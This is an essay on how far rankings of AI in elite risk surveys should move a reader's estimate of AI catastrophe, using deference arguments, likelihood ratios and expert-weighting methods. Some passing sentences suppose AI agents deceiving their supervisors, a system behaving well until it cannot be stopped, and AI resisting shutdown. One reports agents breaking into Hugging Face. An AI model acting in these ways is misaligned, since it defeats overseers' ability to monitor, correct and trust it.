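Events may not show in time whether AI researchers or forecasters have the better estimate of AI catastrophe, so readers have to decide how far to trust other people's judgment. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and then learns that AI has entered the top five risks in a survey of executives. This should probably raise her estimate by a percentage point or two at most, and by almost nothing if the executives were repeating warnings she had already heard.

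### The case for deferring to elites

*Common Sense as a Prior* (Beckstead 2013) recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Beckstead calls their way of thinking "elite common sense". People count as trustworthy if they have done well by standards that many others accept, such as success in science or business. He advises against simply choosing the people you find most impressive, because they probably share your blind spots.

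Beckstead claims only that elites are more reliable than most individuals who disagree with them, not that they are usually right. Even if professional traders were bad at pricing some financial product, an amateur would have no reason to trust his own prices unless he was less prone to the same mistakes. Beckstead also treats elite opinion as only a starting point, which people with unusual evidence can reasonably move away from.

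Lewis (2017) goes further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that your own view should count for no more than that of any other equally capable person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and over thousands of trees he would make smaller errors than if he always sided with the same person. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already reflects whatever he finds persuasive about the leaves, so using that to adjust the average would count it twice.

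Lewis also asks anyone who rejects expert opinion because experts are biased, "How are you better?" A reader who dismisses executives because dread and headlines influence them should ask whether she is influenced any less. But she can accept this point without deferring to executives, because Lewis advises finding the group best placed to answer the question. For AI catastrophe, that is more likely to be AI researchers or practised forecasters. Where the experts disagree, as those two groups do, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

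### Do survey panels qualify?

The panel for the World Economic Forum's GRPS resembles a hypothetical group that Beckstead considers, made up of the most-cited academics in ten disciplines, a hundred of the most respected people in business and a hundred heads of state. He says one drawback of this group is that he would have trouble knowing what its members think, a problem that a survey seems to solve.

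A survey solves only part of the problem, because Beckstead wants to know what trustworthy people would conclude from the reader's evidence, and a survey records what they concluded from their own. An executive who answered the GRPS in August 2025 could not have known that OpenAI agents would break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Beckstead also gives more weight to common sense when people are trying to be right. He expects them to try hard when a mistake would hurt them now, but not necessarily when the consequences are far off. A risk manager has good reason to be careful when deciding whether to insure her company against AI errors, but much less when rating how severe AI risks will be in 2036, which is one of 66 ratings in a questionnaire.

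Elites themselves often defer to specialists, for example to physicists on physics. If most of the Davos panel would defer to AI researchers on AI catastrophe, a reader who defers to the panel ends up with the researchers' estimates, and the ranking adds nothing. This argument is weaker if nobody has real expertise on the question, as Narayanan and Kapoor contend. Beckstead thinks general elite opinion matters more when there are no credible experts. Even then, the reader would need to know what elites believe about catastrophe, which a severity score doesn't measure.

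In the comments under Beckstead's post, Wei Dai describes a case in which elite opinion was a bad starting point. Several film studios preferred Blu-ray discs to a rival format because of BD+, a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to last ten years. Someone broke it a month after the first BD+ discs came out. Wei Dai suspects that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but that the studios never heard this because their consultants had no reason to mention it.

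Wei Dai's remedy is to treat elite opinion as evidence and ask whether the consultants' advice would have been different if the system had been easy to break. A likelihood ratio measures this difference. If the consultants would have approved the system either way, their approval was not evidence that it was secure.

### Goldman's five tests

People who can't judge a technical question themselves can still look for evidence of who is likely to be right. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests five kinds, and elite risk surveys do poorly on most of them.

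| Evidence about an expert | What an elite risk survey offers |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Ranks without reasons, apart from some written comments |
| Agreement with other experts | Plenty, but respondents share many sources |
| Credentials | Strong, though mostly in fields other than AI |
| Interests and biases | Many respondents' companies profit from AI |
| Track record | Mixed on familiar risks, none on AI catastrophe |

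Goldman thinks a track record may be an outsider's best evidence of expertise. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check the prediction. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right shows expertise even to people who can't follow the calculations. Executives could build a similar record by predicting AI incidents or test results.

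An outsider can also learn from a debate between experts, even if the evidence is too technical for the outsider to assess. If one expert rebuts every argument the other makes and the other never manages to reply, Goldman considers this a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. Survey respondents don't have to answer objections, unlike participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

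### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, rejects a general rule of deference. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that trust in a group should depend on whether its members gain by being right and whether anyone can correct their mistakes.

Yudkowsky trusts the stock market's short-term prices for large companies because thousands of well-paid people search for errors in them, and anyone who finds one can profit from a trade that helps correct the price. By contrast, the Bank of Japan's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and outsiders who thought the bank was creating too little money could neither overrule it nor profit from knowing better. Yudkowsky therefore saw nothing arrogant in believing the economics bloggers who said the bank was badly wrong, although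 he was not an economist.

By this standard, elite risk surveys deserve little deference. Nobody pays respondents for rating AI correctly, and someone who is sure the panel has rated it wrongly gains nothing by saying so.

The Japanese example is weaker than Yudkowsky thought. He wrote that Japan's real output had been falling until the central bank changed its policy in 2013, and that it then grew by 2.3%. Barnett (2023) checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession, and Barnett could see no significant change in the trend afterwards. Barnett doesn't say the new policy was a mistake, but the episode is no longer good evidence that an amateur can spot what a central bank has missed.

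The argument about incentives doesn't depend on Japan. Although it is a reason to trust a panel less, it doesn't justify more confidence in your own judgment. Yudkowsky himself warns, in *Living in an inadequate world*, that sloppy thinkers will find a broken institution whenever they look for one.

Beckstead's supporters and critics may disagree less than they seem to. Commenting on the post, Yudkowsky said he was comfortable with elite opinion as a starting point that further evidence can change. For AI catastrophe, the reader already has a better starting point in the researchers' and forecasters' probabilities. She still has to decide how far a ranking should move her estimate from there.

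### From 5% to 7.3%

Suppose AI is 1.5 times as likely to enter the top five in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The reader's 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 1.5 to 19, which is a probability of

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 19) ≈ 7.3%

With a ratio of 1.1, the estimate becomes 1.1 ÷ 20.1, or about 5.5%. Both ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI would reach the top five in either kind of world.

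The starting estimate usually matters more than the survey. The table includes a ratio of 3, which would be very high for a ranking.

| Starting estimate | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction by 2100) | 0.42% | 0.57% | 1.1% |
| 5% (AI researchers) | 5.5% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| 25% (AI safety leaders) | 26.8% | 33.3% | 50% |

Raising an estimate from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI researchers' 5% would take a likelihood ratio of about 14, so no plausible reading of a survey could settle their disagreement.

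A reader can test a ratio by asking what she would have concluded from the opposite result. Suppose she gets a ratio of 1.5 by assuming that AI has a 75% chance of reaching the top five if a catastrophe is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. AI's chance of missing the top five is then 25% if a catastrophe is coming and 50% if it isn't, so a miss would halve her odds of catastrophe and cut her estimate to 2.6%.

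AI rose from 6th to 5th in the latest ten-year GRPS ranking. On these assumptions, a reader who began at 5% would have dropped to 2.6% on seeing AI in 6th place but risen to 7.3% on seeing it in 5th. Such a large difference is hard to defend, since neighbouring risks in that ranking have almost the same score. The reader would do better to consider how likely the actual score is in each kind of world, and a small change in the score should change the estimate only slightly.

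### Which ratio is reasonable?

Ordinary worries about jobs, fraud and misinformation might be enough to put AI in the top five. If they weren't, respondents might still rank it there because they had noticed signs of a coming catastrophe.

Suppose ordinary worries about AI would be enough to put it in the top five 80% of the time, whether or not a catastrophe was coming, and respondents would notice half of all coming catastrophes. AI would then reach the top five 80% of the time if no catastrophe was coming and 90% of the time (80% + 0.5 × 20%) if one was. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, which raises a 5% estimate to 5.6%.

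Even if respondents noticed every coming catastrophe, the ratio would be only 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25, and the estimate would be 6.2%. The ratio can't reach 1.5 if ordinary worries would put AI in the top five more than two-thirds of the time. They probably would by now, since most of the AI problems that respondents raise or the surveys list fall far short of catastrophe. The true ratio for a top-five place is therefore probably closer to 1.1 than to 1.5. False alarms, in which respondents see signs of a catastrophe that isn't coming, would reduce it further.

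A higher ratio could be justified if respondents mentioned loss of control in their written comments, if AI's score rose most among those who work on advanced systems, or if it rose in a year when worries about jobs and misinformation did not. The ratio should be lower if organisers had broadened the AI category, or if AI's score rose just as much among people with no new information.

The ratio also depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Executives could notice the danger if AI systems became dangerous gradually and caused a series of worsening accidents. But if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it, executives would give much the same answers as in a safe world, and the ratio would be close to 1.

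### Why 1,302 people can count as ten

The size of the panel might justify a larger change if people's errors were independent, because the typical error of their average would then shrink with the square root of their number. As Lewis points out, averaging ten people's guesses would make the error about three times smaller than one person's, and averaging a hundred would make it ten times smaller. For the 1,302 GRPS respondents, it would be 36 times smaller.

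But errors that people share don't cancel out. Suppose each person's error has the same variance (the average squared error), written σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average of *n* answers is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

For independent people, *r* is zero and this is simply σ² ÷ *n*. Comparing the two expressions gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

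**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

With 1,302 people and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,302 ÷ 131.1, or about 9.93. Doubling the panel to 2,604 would raise it only to 9.97, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 10 here.

| Correlation between respondents' errors | Effective number of 1,302 respondents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,302 |
| 0.01 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

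Nobody knows how correlated the errors of GRPS respondents are. To measure this, researchers would have to ask them many questions with known answers and see how often they were wrong in the same direction. Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice between any two people, would reduce the panel's effective size by more than nine-tenths. A smaller, more varied panel can therefore be more informative. Fifty people with a correlation of 0.02 would count as about 25 independent respondents.

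Shared bias, such as dread that raises everyone's ratings, remains however large the effective number is.

### Counting the same warning twice

Several people who agree can justify a higher estimate than any of them gives, but only if they have different evidence. Suppose ten executives all start at 5%, and each finds a piece of evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each now says 9.5%. If they all found the same piece, a reader who starts at 5% and learns of it from them should also say 9.5%. If they found ten unrelated pieces, the evidence as a whole is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and she should say 98%. The executives give the same answers in both cases, so she can't tell which case applies from a survey that records only their answers.

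Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second opinion adds to a first only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's devoted followers agree with him either way, so a thousand of them are no more convincing than the guru alone. A follower who repeats only 80% of the guru's claims, regardless of whether they are true, also adds nothing.

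Many executives may be repeating warnings from AI laboratories. Suppose the reader's 5% estimate already accounts for those warnings. If executives pass on 60% of them whether or not they are accurate, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is 60 ÷ 60, or 1, and the estimate stays at 5%. If they check the warnings and pass on 60% of the accurate ones but only 50% of the inaccurate ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the estimate rises to 5.9%.

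According to Goldman, the philosopher John Pollock suggested that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people who work on the same subject are often influenced by the same third person. Goldman's view seems more realistic for AI, where thousands of people quote the few who have inside knowledge of the leading systems.

Goldman says a second opinion is worth having only if the person reached it independently or looked for flaws in the first person's reasons. An executive who has watched her company's AI agents deceive their supervisors has independent evidence, and one who has looked for mistakes in a laboratory's test results has at least checked someone else's evidence.

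Different surveys can also reflect the same evidence. AI ranked high in the latest Allianz, AXA and GRPS surveys. A reader who gave each result a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them would get 3.4, which would raise her estimate from 5% to 15%. If all three panels were reacting to the same rapid spread of AI through business, she should count that development only once, which would raise her estimate to at most 7.3%.

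### When to make a larger change

The best reason for a larger change would be that respondents knew something the public didn't. Suppose an organiser separately surveyed people who had tested unreleased AI models, and most of them were alarmed. If that result had a 60% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance in a safe one, the likelihood ratio would be 3 and a 5% estimate would rise to 13.6%. Lewis suggests testing private evidence by publishing it and seeing whether other experts change their minds. He thinks most people who believe they have evidence that overturns a consensus are mistaken.

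Answers that go against respondents' interests also deserve more weight. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Because company-sponsored studies rarely criticise a drug, one that does deserves attention. A warning from an executive whose company sells AI could deserve attention for the same reason, unless she also stood to gain from the warning.

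If specialists became more worried several months before a story broke, while the public didn't, the specialists were probably reacting to something other than coverage of the story. AXA's yearly surveys are too infrequent to show this, but monthly surveys of both groups could show which group became more worried first.

Respondents could also state probabilities. If a panel's median estimate of a defined catastrophe rose from 2% to 6%, readers would know what its members believed and how much their views had changed. Readers would still have to decide how good the members' judgment was, which is easier if someone has scored their earlier forecasts.

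### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the *classical model*, which gives the most influence to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain it in *Expert Elicitation*.

1. The experts answer the questions of real interest and also a set of test questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
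2. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, and a high figure with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.
3. The analysts calculate how likely an expert with accurate probabilities would be to do this badly by chance. Out of ten test questions, about one true answer should fall outside the expert's range. The chance that three or more do is 7%, and for five or more it is 0.2%. This becomes the expert's accuracy score.
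4. The analysts also give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight at all.

Experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges, because information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands.

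For example, three experts might estimate the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 40%. Their accuracy scores are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.002, and their information scores are 1, 2 and 3. With an accuracy cutoff of 0.01, the third expert gets no weight. Multiplying the other two experts' accuracy and information scores gives 0.5 and 0.1, so they get 83% and 17% of the weight. The combined estimate would be 3.3%, compared with 17.3% for a simple average.

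The test questions matter because many experts do badly on them. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Cooke writes in Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. Organisers of elite risk surveys, however, often choose people for their status.

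Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the experts' weights using about 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat an equal-weight combination in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability that the weighted combination would win at least 42 studies would be about one in 5.5 million.

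Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges, though they were less accurate. Their average accuracy score on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy modest, but it could fail to be worth accepting for catastrophes, where an analyst may prefer to keep the extreme possibilities that a narrower range leaves out.

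The way analysts combine the answers can also change the estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533. When the analysts combined the experts' full ranges and then took the middle of the result, they got close to 200, even though they gave every expert equal weight. A survey that asks only for a best guess therefore loses useful information.

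Other researchers have questioned whether the weights work on new questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes several attempts to test this by splitting the questions into two sets, with uneven early results. Some critics also worried that experts' high scores might be luck. Cooke and colleagues responded by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from one another far more than the shuffled ones did, which luck alone could hardly explain. Much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, but the data are public, so other researchers can check it.

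An organiser could try the method on AI by asking executives to give ranges for next quarter's AI test scores, the number of reported AI incidents and the share of companies using AI agents. The method would probably be less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as an AI catastrophe would. And if executives' accuracy were as unrelated to their estimates of long-term risks as the tournament participants' was, giving more weight to the accurate executives would barely change the panel's typical estimate of catastrophe.

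### What the surveys measure more directly

Elite risk surveys are much better evidence of what powerful people are paying attention to, and so of where money and effort will go. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that large companies will spend much more on AI safeguards next year. If AI would enter Allianz's top five 90% of the time when such spending is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 3, and AI's entry raises the estimate to 75%. These figures are also illustrative, but a ratio of 3 is far more plausible here than for catastrophe, because risk managers help decide what their companies spend.

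Attention to a risk can change the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous AI failure begins and a 25% chance that nobody stops it, so the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If attention led governments to hire more inspectors and give them the power to shut systems down, the chance that nobody stops a failure might fall to 20%, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 4%. If news that executives are worried draws that kind of attention, it could be a reason to lower an estimate.

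Answers about preparedness could raise the estimate. Only 9% of the AXA experts who ranked AI highly thought public authorities were well prepared for it. If this persuaded a reader that the chance of nobody stopping a failure was 30% instead of 25%, her estimate would rise from 5% to 6%. She should make this change only if she had previously thought the authorities were better prepared, because otherwise she has already accounted for their weakness in her 5%.

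The effect of attention also depends on what people are worried about. A company that fears deepfake fraud will buy detection software, but that software does little to control an AI system that resists shutdown. Officials who conclude that AI is extremely powerful may regulate it, or may fund faster development for fear of falling behind a rival country.

Rankings can influence policy even when they are poor evidence of danger. A board may put AI on its agenda because AI came second in a survey, even if most respondents were copying one another. Researchers could use the past two decades of rankings to measure this influence. They would check whether a risk's rise in the rankings comes before new laws or larger safety budgets, after controlling for events and news that might have caused both.
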